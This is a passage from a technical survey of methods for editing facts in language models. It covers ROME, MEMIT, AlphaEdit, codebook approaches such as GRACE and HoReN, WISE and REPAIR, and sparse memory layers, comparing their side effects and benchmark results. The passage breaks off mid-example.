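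The layer uses a much larger share of its entries for each input than a sparse memory does. Each layer had 4,096 entries, and a typical input activated 10% to 50% of them, whereas a search in the memory layer of Lin and colleagues keeps 32 out of a million. The entries also work in combination. In every layer, for at least 68% of inputs, the word ranked highest by the layer's output was not the word ranked highest by any single value. Many language models, including GPT-2, use a smoother function $f$ that almost never gives exactly zero, so practically every entry contributes something to every output.

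### How ROME writes a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced rank-one model editing (ROME), which treats the layer's second matrix, $W$, as the whole memory. The vector $k$ that enters $W$ lists how strongly the input activated each entry, and $Wk$ is the layer's output. Editing papers call $k$ a key, but the network computes a new $k$ for each input, so it acts as a query.

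Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME works in four steps:

1. Choose a layer. The researchers added noise to the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, then restored parts of the network's activity one at a time. Middle feed-forward layers, at the last token of the name, proved especially important for recovering the answer.
2. Compute the query $k_*$ for "Space Needle" at that token, averaged over short random texts that end with the name.
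3. Search by gradient descent for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
4. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, while disturbing the outputs for other queries as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution. Let $C$ be the sum of $kk^\top$ over the queries from a sample of Wikipedia text. The new matrix is

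$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

### The fraction that another input receives

To find the side effect on another query $k$, we apply both matrices to it and subtract:

$$\hat W k - Wk = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction is a single number, and the vector after it is the change that ROME made for the edited fact. So every other query receives the same change, multiplied by the fraction. For example, if $k_* = (1, 0)$, $k = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $C$ is the identity matrix, the fraction is $0.6/1$, so $k$ receives 60% of the edit.

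ROME in effect adds one entry to the layer, with $C^{-1}k_*$ as its key and a multiple of the change as its value. The layer adds this value to its output for every input, scaled by a dot product with the key, whereas a sparse lookup selects the best matches or applies a cut-off. In the four-entry codebook from the start, (1, 0) retrieves entry 1 and (0.6, 0.8) retrieves entry 2, so editing the value of entry 1 does not affect the result for (0.6, 0.8). In the discrete key-value bottleneck, the corresponding fraction is the share of codebooks in which the two inputs pick the same key.

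The matrix $C$ reduces the side effects on common queries. Suppose the Wikipedia sample contains so many queries like (0.6, 0.8) that $C$ has ten times as much weight in that direction as at right angles to it. The fraction for (0.6, 0.8) then falls from 60% to 9%.

A change in one layer's output may not change the model's answer, because later layers may cancel its effect. Meng and colleagues used the CounterFact benchmark to measure how edits affect answers. For an edit to count as reliable, the new answer only has to become more probable than the old one. The benchmark tests locality by asking the same question about other subjects that share the edited subject's original answer, and checking that this answer is still more probable than the new one. With single edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% for reliability and 96.4% for generality. Locality was 75.4%, compared with 78.1% before editing.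 Ordinary training of one layer reduced locality to 40.4%. One ROME edit therefore rarely changes an answer about another subject, but the side effects of many edits add up.

### Writing many facts together

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts. Their version, MEMIT, minimises the squared error on the new facts plus the squared error on old ones. Let $K_1$ hold the queries of the new facts as columns, and let $R$ hold the changes in output that those facts need. The update to $W$ is

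$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a weight for the old knowledge, typically 15,000. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME and MEMIT pursue the same objective, but ROME requires the new fact to hold exactly while MEMIT tolerates some error. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six of them in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights.

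Tolerating error does not make an edit more selective. With one new fact and one layer, MEMIT gives the edited query $k_*$ a share $s/(1+s)$ of the intended change, where $s = k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*$. Another query $k$ receives a share $k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k/(1+s)$. The ratio of the second share to the first is ROME's fraction, so MEMIT makes a weaker edit with the same relative side effect. Its advantage comes from solving for all the facts jointly, so each part of the update accounts for the others.

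This helps a lot when editing many facts. After 10,000 CounterFact edits in a single batch, GPT-J scored 98.9% for reliability and 88.6% for generality, while locality fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. After ROME made the same edits one at a time, all three scores were about 50%. Each test only compares the probabilities of the old and new answers, so a model with no preference between them would also score about 50%.

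However, corrections usually arrive over time, and MEMIT loses much of its advantage when it makes them one by one. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that locality fell steadily as MEMIT added up to 2,000 single facts to GPT-J, and that it declined similarly with ROME.

### AlphaEdit's guarantee

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to rule out damage to old knowledge altogether. They represent that knowledge by a matrix $K_0$, which holds the queries from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. They then find the directions at right angles to all of these queries, known as the null space, and build a matrix $P$ that removes everything else from an update. By construction $PK_0 = 0$, so

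$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

and the layer's output for every preserved query stays the same. It also stays the same for any query that is a weighted sum of preserved ones.

For one edit to one layer, $P$ replaces $C^{-1}$ in the fraction, which becomes $k_*^\top Pk \,/\, k_*^\top Pk_*$. The table compares the methods on the two-dimensional example, with (0.6, 0.8) as the query to protect. It shows the change at each query as a share of the change at the edited query.

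| Query | ROME, $C$ = identity | ROME, $C$ weighted ten to one | AlphaEdit | Nearest-key lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| (0.6, 0.8), protected | 60% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| (−0.8, 0.6), unprotected | −80% | −118% | −125% | 0% |

AlphaEdit fully protects the chosen query, but the output for the unprotected query now changes more than the output for the edited one, and in the opposite direction. To leave (0.6, 0.8) unaffected, the update can use only the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6). A real layer has thousands of directions, so the effect may be smaller, but the projection still doesn't protect queries outside the span of the sample.

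The guarantee is only approximate in practice. A query in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 numbers, and 100,000 varied queries would normally leave no direction completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the preserved queries use it, is at most 0.01. Facts from earlier edits get weaker protection because AlphaEdit only penalises changes to them.

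With an exact null space, the outputs for preserved queries would stay the same even after 10,000 edits, because a sum of updates that each leave the outputs for $K_0$ unchanged also leaves them unchanged. But all the edits must share a limited set of directions, so they can interfere with one another. Side effects also accumulate for queries outside the sample, and the small errors from the cut-off can grow with the total change.

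After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% for reliability and 94.2% for generality, while MEMIT scored about 65% for both. Locality, measured on questions about other subjects, fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT. Preserving 100,000 sampled facts, as AlphaEdit does, evidently did not protect all the facts near them.

### What happened after more edits

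Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the tests with the original code. Their scores for reliability, generality and locality after 2,000 CounterFact edits closely matched the published ones. They then continued to 10,000 edits.

| Model | Measure | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | reliability | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
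| | locality | 89.5% | 69.0% | 49.5% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | reliability | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| | locality | 87.1% | 66.5% | 46.7% | 44.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | reliability | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| | locality | 78.1% | 66.1% | 51.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-J | reliability | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| | locality | 83.4% | 75.7% | 51.4% | 62.2% |

At 5,000 edits, all four models scored close to 50%, which is what a model with no preference would score. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may have filled up. A full null space would not explain why GPT-J recovered almost completely after another 5,000 edits. They leave open whether that recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation, so 5,000 edits is a doubtful estimate of the method's limit.

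Other tests give better evidence of lasting damage, at least for Llama 3 8B. After 10,000 edits, its score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1. GPT-J's scores fell less, though several were low to begin with.

How well AlphaEdit works also depends on the model's design. After 2,000 edits, Qwen2.5-3B scored 99.8% for reliability and lost only 4 points of locality, but Gemma-2-2B scored just 45.3% for reliability. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward layer, and the researchers suspect that this distorts the change AlphaEdit calculates. Phi-3 also failed, but it had scored close to 50% on the same test before any edits, so its result is weak evidence about AlphaEdit.

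The edited models also wrote incoherent text in this study, although their probability scores matched those in the original paper. Suresh and Hariharan found a fault in the code that generates text, but working around it did not solve the problem. They could not tell whether the remaining damage came from the software or the edits.

### Side effects that standard tests miss

CounterFact's locality questions are about other subjects, but the formula predicts the largest side effects on other facts about the same subject. Most language models process text from left to right, so the query at the end of the subject's name depends only on the text up to that point. "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle was designed by" therefore produce the same query there, and the fraction is 100% for both, whatever $C$ and $P$ are. Only a careful choice of $v_*$ can change the city without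 affecting the designer.

Ye and colleagues tested whether edits spread to other questions. The table shows how often a model assigned a higher probability to the edit's new answer than to the correct answer on a different question. For example, a model might rate "Paris" as more probable than the correct name when asked who designed the Space Needle.

| Model | Question | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
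|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | same subject, another fact | 2.2% | 57.4% | 72.9% |
| | another subject, same kind of fact | 10.4% | 15.5% | 18.3% |
| Mistral-7B | same subject, another fact | 2.4% | 50.9% | 70.3% |
| | another subject, same kind of fact | 16.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | same subject, another fact | 6.3% | 67.3% | 75.3% |
| | another subject, same kind of fact | 13.8% | 18.4% | 18.6% |

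Editing raised the error rate by 3 to 8 points for other subjects, but by 48 to 71 points for other facts about the edited subject. A benchmark that tests only other subjects would miss most of this increase.

Part of the problem is how the methods find $v_*$. They usually search with a learning rate of 0.5, which produces output vectors of abnormal length. When Ye and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.01, the lengths returned to normal. With this change alone, MEMIT did better on every measure than a variant designed to stop the new answer from spreading.

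*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied a newer kind of model, which fills in masked words using the text on both sides. The best place to edit was again an early or middle feed-forward layer at the subject's last token. In these models, the words after the subject can influence the query, so different questions about one subject need not produce identical queries. But the locality test again used other subjects, so we do not know whether the edits were any more selective.

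In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects by adding random noise to existing CounterFact prompts. They added it to the vectors for the subject, the rest of the statement or the whole prompt, then compared the network's final internal vector before and after editing. A score of 100 means the vector still points in the same direction. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 54, MEMIT 65 and AlphaEdit 68. AlphaEdit appeared to disturb the network much less on CounterFact's standard locality test, where it scored 70.1%, only 9 points below the unedited model.

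These scores probably overstate the harm, because a slightly noisy copy of an edited prompt may still mean the same thing, in which case its vector should change. The researchers also measured stability on ordinary text prompts related to the original facts, where AlphaEdit scored 76. This is further evidence of widespread changes, but a change in an internal vector may not change the answer. Ye and colleagues' evidence is easier to interpret because it concerns specific wrong answers.

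### What sparse routing would gain, and at what cost

AlphaEdit needs a sample of the knowledge to be preserved, whereas the guarantee of a sparse memory also covers facts that were not sampled. This guarantee holds after any number of edits, as long as the input selects none of the edited entries.

Sparse routing does not by itself separate two facts about the same subject. If the memory took its query at the end of "Space Needle", questions about the building's city and its designer would retrieve the same entries, and an edit to one fact would again affect the other. Taking the query at the end of the whole prompt could separate them, but the edit might then miss more reworded questions. ROME avoids many of these misses because paraphrases contain the subject's name and so receive nearly the full change. Prompts about other facts contain the same name, so ROME damages those facts too.

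Codebooks and memory layers also add parts to the model. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change existing weights, so they don't increase the model's size or running time, and they work on many finished models. A codebook has to store its entries and search them whenever the model runs. The extra storage can be small. If each edit needed one entry, with 4,096 numbers in the key and 4,096 in the value, 10,000 edits would add 82 million numbers, or about 1% of an 8-billion-weight model. A memory layer is harder to add, because developers have to train it along with the language model.

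## Can a codebook added to a finished language model correct single facts?

A codebook can correct a fact in a finished language model without changing any of the model's weights. GRACE, an early system of this kind, reliably corrected answers to the exact prompts it had stored but missed most rewordings. HoReN, which appeared in May 2026, catches most rewordings on a standard benchmark. But it still changes many answers it should leave alone when a different question is about the same subject as an edit.

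### How GRACE stores a correction

Hartvigsen and colleagues designed GRACE to fix errors one at a time while a model is in use. It attaches an empty codebook to one layer of the model. When someone reports a wrong answer, GRACE creates an entry in four steps:

1. It runs the prompt through the model and saves the vector that enters the chosen layer. This becomes the key.
2. It creates a value, which starts as random numbers and takes the place of the layer's output.
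3. It adjusts the value by gradient descent, usually for 100 steps, until the later layers turn it into the corrected answer. The model's own weights stay frozen.
4. It stores the key and value with the corrected answer, known as the label, and a radius.

From then on, every input to that layer serves as a query. Let $k_{i^*}$ be the nearest key to the query $q$, with value $v_{i^*}$ and radius $\varepsilon_{i^*}$, and let $F$ be the original layer. The output is

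$$h = \begin{cases} v_{i^*} & \text{if } \lVert q - k_{i^*} \rVert < \varepsilon_{i^*} \\ F(q) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In models that write text, GRACE makes this replacement only at the last token of the prompt. Replacing that one vector can be enough to make the model produce a whole corrected sentence.

### Add, expand or split

A new edit may be close to an old one, so GRACE checks for overlap before storing it. Let $d$ be the distance from the new query to the nearest key, $\varepsilon$ that key's radius, and $\varepsilon_0$ the usual starting radius for new entries.

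- **Add:** if $d > \varepsilon + \varepsilon_0$, the two regions would not overlap, and GRACE creates a new entry with radius $\varepsilon_0$.
- **Expand:** if they would overlap and the labels are the same, GRACE increases the old radius by $\varepsilon_0$ and creates no new entry.
- **Split:** if they would overlap and the labels differ, GRACE creates a new entry and sets both radii to $d/2$.

Suppose the queries lie on a line and $\varepsilon_0$ is 1. The first edit has its key at 0 and the label "Paris". The second edit is at 1.6, less than 2 away from the first key, so GRACE has to expand or split.

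| Second edit | Entry at 0 acts on | Entry at 1.6 acts on |
|---|---|---|
| not yet made | −1 to 1 | – |
| same label, "Paris" | −2 to 2 | – |
| different label, "Rome" | −0.8 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.4 |

Expanding avoids adding an entry, but the region grows in both directions. An input at −1.5 now gets "Paris", although the second edit was on the other side. Splitting can undo part of the first edit. A paraphrase at −0.9 used to get "Paris" and now gets the original model's answer, while one at 0.9 gets "Rome".

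Even adding an entry can undo an earlier edit. Suppose the second edit was "Paris", so the first entry now has a radius of 2, and a third edit arrives at 3.1, just far enough away for GRACE to add a new entry. The new entry acts from 2.1 to 4.1. The second edit's query, at 1.6, is now nearer to the key at 3.1 than to the key at 0. The lookup checks only the nearest key's radius, and 1.6 lies outside it, so the original model answers and the second correction is lost. The published rules therefore protect inputs outside every radius, but they do not always protect earlier edits from later ones.

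### Early results

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on T5, BERT and GPT-2 XL, all small models by today's standards. The table shows scores after the last edit. T5 is scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer, and BERT by accuracy. GPT-2 XL is scored by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

| Model and task | Edits | Entries | Original test data, before → after | Past edits |
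|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (60 million weights), ZsRE questions | 1,000 | 137 | 0.72 → 0.69 | 0.96 |
| BERT (110 million), topics of US Supreme Court rulings | 381 | 252 | 0.99 → 0.81 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), false sentences in biographies | 1,392 | 1,341 | 15.98 → 15.84 | 7.14 |

The alternatives to the codebook did more damage to GPT-2 XL. Training the model's weights on each correction raised its perplexity on ordinary web text from 16 to 1,449. Editing it with ROME raised that perplexity to 30, and the model barely learned the corrections, with a perplexity of 104 on them.

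BERT's weights never changed, so the 18-point drop in its accuracy on older rulings must come entirely from rulings that fell inside an edit's radius. The task made this likely because the researchers had merged some topics in the training labels, such as First Amendment and civil rights cases, and the edits separated them again. Similar rulings therefore needed different answers before and after the change.

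The T5 result does not show that correcting one wording of a question is enough to fix its other wordings. Each entry served about seven edits, but the 1,000 edits were five wordings each of 200 questions, and GRACE had received corrections for several wordings of the same question.

### What happens to paraphrases

The starting radius sets the balance between misses and collisions. When Hartvigsen and colleagues raised it, T5 answered more unseen wordings correctly but did worse on its original questions. With a very small radius of 0.1, 60% of the unseen wordings eventually fell inside some entry, but by then the codebook had grown to 547 entries after 1,000 inputs. A codebook at a middle layer recognised new wordings better than one at an early or late layer. As the Pittsburgh and Portsmouth prompts showed, no radius can work when an unrelated prompt lies closer to the key than a paraphrase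 does.

Later comparisons gave each method only one wording of each fact. When Wang and colleagues tested WISE on LLaMA-2-7B, they measured GRACE's generality at 0.36 after one edit, 0.15 after 100 and 0.08 after 1,000. Fang and colleagues, who developed HoReN, measured GRACE's generality at between 0.01 and 0.06 on four newer models after 100 to 1,000 edits.

Misses alone may not explain scores this low, because a paraphrase that misses every entry gets the unedited model's answer, which is sometimes right. *REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a later editing method, reports 25% accuracy on ZsRE for the unedited LLaMA-3-8B, whereas GRACE's generality on that model was only 0.01 to 0.02. Unless the two teams scored answers very differently, some paraphrases must have reached the wrong entry. *REPAIR* gives an example of this kind of error from older editing methods, in which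 an edited model answered "Yemen" when asked which family the genus Platypatrobus belongs to.

The comparisons may also be unfair to GRACE. Fang and colleagues chose HoReN's threshold separately for each model but gave GRACE a starting radius of 1 on every model, even though typical distances between vectors differ from model to model. With a radius tuned in the same way, GRACE might have caught more paraphrases, though with somewhat worse locality.

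### How HoReN finds the right entry

HoReN keeps GRACE's frozen model and its codebook at a single layer, but changes the lookup:

1. It averages the vectors entering the layer over the last 60% of the prompt's tokens (50% for one model).
2. It scales the average to length one, which gives the query $q$. The keys also have length one, so the dot product $q \cdot k_i$ is their cosine similarity. This is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.
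3. It moves the query slightly towards the keys it resembles.
4. It finds the key most similar to the moved query. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, HoReN adds that entry's value to the layer's output at the last token. Otherwise the original model runs unchanged.

The third step comes from Hopfield networks, a type of memory that recovers a stored pattern from a noisy version of it. HoReN gives each key a share of the weight by softmax, combines the keys into a target $r$, and moves the query a tenth of the way towards it:

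$$p_i = \frac{e^{20\, q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{20\, q \cdot k_j}}, \qquad r = \frac{\sum_i p_i k_i}{\lVert \sum_i p_i k_i \rVert}, \qquad q' = \frac{0.9\,q + 0.1\,r}{\lVert 0.9\,q + 0.1\,r \rVert}$$

On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the threshold is 0.85. If one key gets almost all the weight, $r$ is practically that key. A paraphrase's similarity then rises from 0.83 to 0.86, which is enough to match, while an unrelated question's similarity rises from 0.50 to only 0.58, which is too low.

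Fang and colleagues tested each change on LLaMA-3.1-8B after 1,000 ZsRE edits:

| Lookup | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE, with averaged tokens | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| with vectors of length one | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| with length one and the Hopfield step (HoReN) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| with the Hopfield step only | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.07 |

The Hopfield step accounts for most of the gain in generality, which is surprising because it can turn a query by at most about 6 degrees. When one key dominates, the step has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.85 to about 0.82. Most of the paraphrases it helped match must therefore have been just outside the threshold. Fang and colleagues kept the threshold fixed in this comparison, so it does not show how many of those paraphrases a lower threshold would have matched without the step.

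Repeating the step reduces locality, because unrelated queries also move towards the stored keys. Locality was about 0.95 with two steps, 0.6 with four and 0.07 with eight or more. The researchers also prove that if each step moves the query all the way to the weighted average of the keys, the query settles at a point among the stored keys wherever it began.

For the same reason, HoReN stores the original query $q$ as the key for a new edit, rather than the moved query $q'$, so the key stays where the frozen model places its prompt. The moved query is closer to the existing keys than $q$ is. If HoReN stored it, the next edit's query would move towards a slightly tighter group, and over thousands of edits the keys would crowd together until the lookup could no longer separate them.

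HoReN also handles overlapping edits more simply than GRACE. If a new edit matches an entry with the same label, HoReN trains that entry's value a little further. If the labels differ, it adds an entry and leaves the old one unchanged.

### Results over thousands of edits

The next table shows scores for LLaMA-3.1-8B after 10,000 ZsRE edits made one after another. UltraEdit, like AlphaEdit, changes the model's weights, but it calculates each change in a single step.

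| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| UltraEdit | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| HoReN | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Fang and colleagues extended the HoReN test to 50,000 edits. Reliability stayed above 0.99 and generality above 0.91, but locality fell to 0.89. The weights were still frozen, so this decline means more unrelated questions matched an entry as the codebook filled up.

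HoReN did about as well on a 32-billion-weight model, with a generality of 0.90 after 10,000 edits. On GPT-OSS-20B, generality was only 0.66. That model divides its feed-forward layers among many "experts", so the researchers had to attach the codebook to an attention layer instead.

ZsRE is an easy test of locality. WikiBigEdit is harder because its locality questions cover other facts with the same subject and a related kind of relation. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B, HoReN scored 0.99 for reliability, 0.75 for generality and 0.65 for locality. AlphaEdit scored 0.80, 0.62 and 0.19.

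A locality of 0.65 means about a third of the tokens in answers to unedited questions changed. HoReN's query covers more than the subject's name, but evidently not enough to distinguish different facts about the same subject. Fang and colleagues point out that WikiBigEdit's prompts are longer and may contain several names or dates, which a single averaged vector represents poorly.

Choosing how many tokens to average involves a trade-off between generality and locality. Averaging only the last 30% of the tokens or fewer lowered generality on ZsRE to between 0.47 and 0.67, because paraphrases often end differently. Averaging 80% or more lowered locality to between 0.74 and 0.84, because many unrelated prompts begin the same way.

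### Sending edits to a copy of a layer

WISE copies the second matrix of one feed-forward layer, $W$, and trains only the copy, $W'$, on the edits. For each input, it then has to choose between the two matrices. With $a$ for the vector that enters the matrix, it calculates

$$\Delta(x) = \lVert a\,(W' - W) \rVert$$

which measures how differently the two matrices respond to the input. Training pushes this number up for edited prompts and down for unrelated ones. WISE uses the lowest number among the edited prompts as its threshold, and sends any input above it through the copy.

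This protects unrelated inputs as long as they stay below the threshold. But the edits share the weights of the copy, so they can damage one another. To limit this, WISE divides the edits into groups, trains a random fifth of the weights on each group, and then merges the results. Any two groups still share a fifth of their weights.

In tests by Wang and colleagues on LLaMA-2-7B, WISE kept a locality of 1.00 throughout. But its reliability fell from 0.98 after one edit to 0.90 after 100 and 0.77 after 1,000, and its generality fell from 0.92 to 0.81 and then 0.72. WISE therefore handles paraphrases much better than GRACE, but it loses a larger share of its edits as more are added.

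REPAIR, first released in October 2025, tries to stop this loss by training on similar edits together and checking how many past edits now fail. When too many fail, it deletes the copy with the highest error rate and trains a new one on the failed edits. When it merges copies, it gives more weight to those with lower training error.

In its developers' tests on LLaMA-3-8B, REPAIR scored 0.68 for reliability, 0.65 for generality and 0.89 for locality after 1,000 edits, while WISE scored 0.45, 0.44 and 0.51. We should treat this comparison with caution because some of the REPAIR paper's other scores match those in the WISE paper to two decimal places, even though the WISE paper used a different model, LLaMA-2-7B. The matching scores are those for GRACE after 1,000 edits and for another method, DEFER, after both 1 and 1,000 edits.

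Fang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on REPAIR, found a locality of 0.99 for WISE on LLaMA-3-8B, nearly twice the figure in the REPAIR paper. In their tests on a smaller DeepSeek model, REPAIR scored 0.59 for reliability and 0.57 for generality after 1,000 ZsRE edits. WISE scored 0.49 and 0.47, and HoReN scored 0.94 and 0.79. REPAIR seems to improve on WISE, but probably by less than its own paper suggests.

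REPAIR's routing is also imperfect. After only 100 edits, the model's score on the MMLU exam fell from 65.9% to 63.3%. Perfect routing would have left the score unchanged, so some exam questions must have gone through an edited copy.

### Storage and speed

Fang and colleagues compared the costs on LLaMA-3.1-8B after 1,000 edits. The storage figures leave out the codebooks' keys.

| Method | Extra numbers stored | Time per edit | Time per query |
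|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 4.10 million | 1.69 s | 100 ms |
| HoReN | 4.09 million | 1.67 s | 100 ms |
| WISE | 58.72 million | 1.67 s | 30 ms |
| AlphaEdit | 0 | 3.99 s | 30 ms |

A codebook grows with every new entry, while WISE's copied matrix stays the same size however many edits it holds. Fang and colleagues estimate that HoReN needs more storage than WISE after 14,000 to 15,000 edits. That estimate leaves out the keys, which they say would roughly double HoReN's storage. Including them would lower the crossover to about 7,000 edits, or to about 3,200 if each key has 14,336 numbers, like the vectors that enter the copied matrix.

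Adding a codebook slows the model down. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that T5 took 1.32 times as long per query with GRACE, and that the delay stayed constant as the codebook grew to about 4,500 entries, because the hardware compares all the keys at once. Fang and colleagues found that queries took more than three times as long with a codebook as with AlphaEdit, which adds nothing to the model.

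The search can account for little of the delay. Comparing one query with 1,000 keys takes at most about 14 million multiplications, while the model performs roughly 8 billion for each token. Most of the delay probably comes from the software, so better code might remove it.

### Withdrawing or replacing an edit

An operator can read the label stored with each entry in a GRACE codebook and check which prompts reach that entry. Detaching the whole codebook restores the original model exactly, because the model's weights never changed. The operator can also switch off WISE's copy, but can't easily remove a single edit from it, because many edits have changed the same weights.

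Deleting one codebook entry does not always undo exactly one edit. In the example with keys on a line, two edits with the label "Paris" share an entry, so deleting it removes both. If the second edit's label is "Rome" instead, deleting its entry leaves the first with a radius of 0.8 rather than its original 1. To undo one edit without affecting the others, the operator would need to keep a log of all the edits and rebuild the codebook without the unwanted one. At HoReN's speed on LLaMA-3.1-8B, rebuilding a codebook from 10,000 edits would take about four and a half hours.

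Replacing an edit can also fail. Suppose an operator has corrected the answer to "Who is the prime minister?" and the country then elects someone else. The same prompt produces the same query, at a distance of 0 from the stored key, but the new edit has a different label. Under GRACE's published rules, this causes a split, which adds a second entry and sets both radii to 0. Neither entry can then be applied, so the model gives the answer it gave before either edit.

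HoReN would add a second entry with the same key as the first, and its published rules do not determine which entry takes precedence. Fang and colleagues leave conflicts between edits made at different times to future work. For now, the safe procedure with either system is to delete the old entry before adding the new one.

A correction also does not extend to other facts that depend on it. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, an edit changes a model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID. The answer about the second-to-last pandemic should then become swine flu, but it stays the same. The operator would have to notice this and add another entry.

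## Can memory layers take in new facts without damaging old skills?

A memory layer can take in new facts with little damage to old skills if training avoids the entries the model uses most widely. Lin and colleagues showed this in October 2025 on a model with 1.3 billion weights. Tests from 2026 also found little damage to general skills, but the models usually learned less than with LoRA, and new material could overwrite what the memory had learned earlier.

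### How a memory layer works

A memory layer stands where a transformer would otherwise have a feed-forward layer. For each token's vector $x$, it uses the blended lookup described at the start, in which softmax gives shares $s_i$ to the set $I$ of the $k$ best-matching entries. It then applies a gate, which makes each number in the blended value $y$ larger or smaller depending on $x$, and a last matrix, which converts the result to the size the model expects:

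$$y = \sum_{i \in I} s_i v_i, \qquad \text{output} = W_2^\top\big(y \odot \operatorname{silu}(W_1^\top x)\big), \qquad \operatorname{silu}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching coordinates. The silu function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the gate can suppress parts of a retrieved value that do not suit the token.

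Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) added this gate in *Memory Layers at Scale* because it made the layers train better. They built the layers to hold facts in a table that can grow without adding much computation per token. A dense model with 134 million weights scored 7.7 on TriviaQA, and a version with about a million memory entries scored 18.8. With 64 million entries, a 1.3-billion-weight model came close to a 7-billion-weight Llama model trained with ten times as much computation.

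Replacing more than three feed-forward layers with memory layers made a model worse, so the dense layers evidently do something a lookup can't.

Lin and colleagues replaced one of their model's 22 feed-forward layers with a memory of about a million values, each made up of 1,024 numbers, for a total of roughly a billion numbers. For each token, the layer runs four parallel lookups, called heads, which retrieve 32 entries each, or 128 in total. The paper gives the total as 1,024 at one point, but this must be a slip, because it gets that figure by multiplying the same 32 and 4. Each token therefore uses about 131,000 of the numbers stored as values, whereas the feed-forward layer used all 50 million of its weights.

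### Searching a million keys

Comparing every query with a million keys would be far too slow. Memory layers avoid this with product keys, which Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*. The layer stores two lists of 1,024 half-keys each. Joining any half-key from the first list to any from the second gives a full key, so the layer has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 keys without storing each one.

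The layer splits the query in half too. The score of a full key is then the sum of two smaller scores, one for each half. Suppose each list has only three half-keys, and we want the two best full keys. The first list's scores are 5, 4 and 1, and the second list's are 6, 3 and 0. We keep the best two from each list, which gives four candidates:

| | Second half scores 6 | Second half scores 3 |
|---|---|---|
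| First half scores 5 | 11 | 8 |
| First half scores 4 | 10 | 7 |

The two best full keys score 11 and 10. We did not need to check any full key containing a discarded half-key, because replacing that half-key with either of the two best in its list gives a higher total, so at least two other full keys score higher. The same argument works for the best 32, so the shortcut always finds the same entries as a full search.

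The layer compares the query's halves with 2,048 half-keys, which takes about a thousandth as many multiplications as a full search. It then adds the half-key scores for each of the 32 × 32 = 1,024 candidates. Each head has its own half-keys, but all heads share the same values.

Training product keys would make edits less local, because each half-key belongs to 1,024 full keys. Training one half-key to store a single fact would change all 1,024. Lin and colleagues avoid this by freezing the keys and training only the values.

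### Ranking entries by how specific they are

A codebook for single corrections adds an entry for each new fact. A memory layer usually has no empty entries to fill, because the whole table has already been trained on general text. Learning a fact therefore means choosing which existing values to change, and those values may already be in use.

Sparse memory finetuning, the method of Lin and colleagues, chooses them with TF-IDF, a formula from document search. A search engine gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one document but rare in the rest of the collection. Here the entries play the part of words and a training batch plays the part of the document. The collection is 1,000 random batches of ordinary web text, which the researchers ran through the model beforehand. An entry $i$ scores

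$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

where $c(i)$ is the number of times the current batch retrieves the entry, $|B|$ is the number of background batches (1,000), and $b(i)$ is the number of those batches that retrieved the entry at least once.

Suppose a batch makes 100,000 lookups and we compare two of the entries it retrieves:
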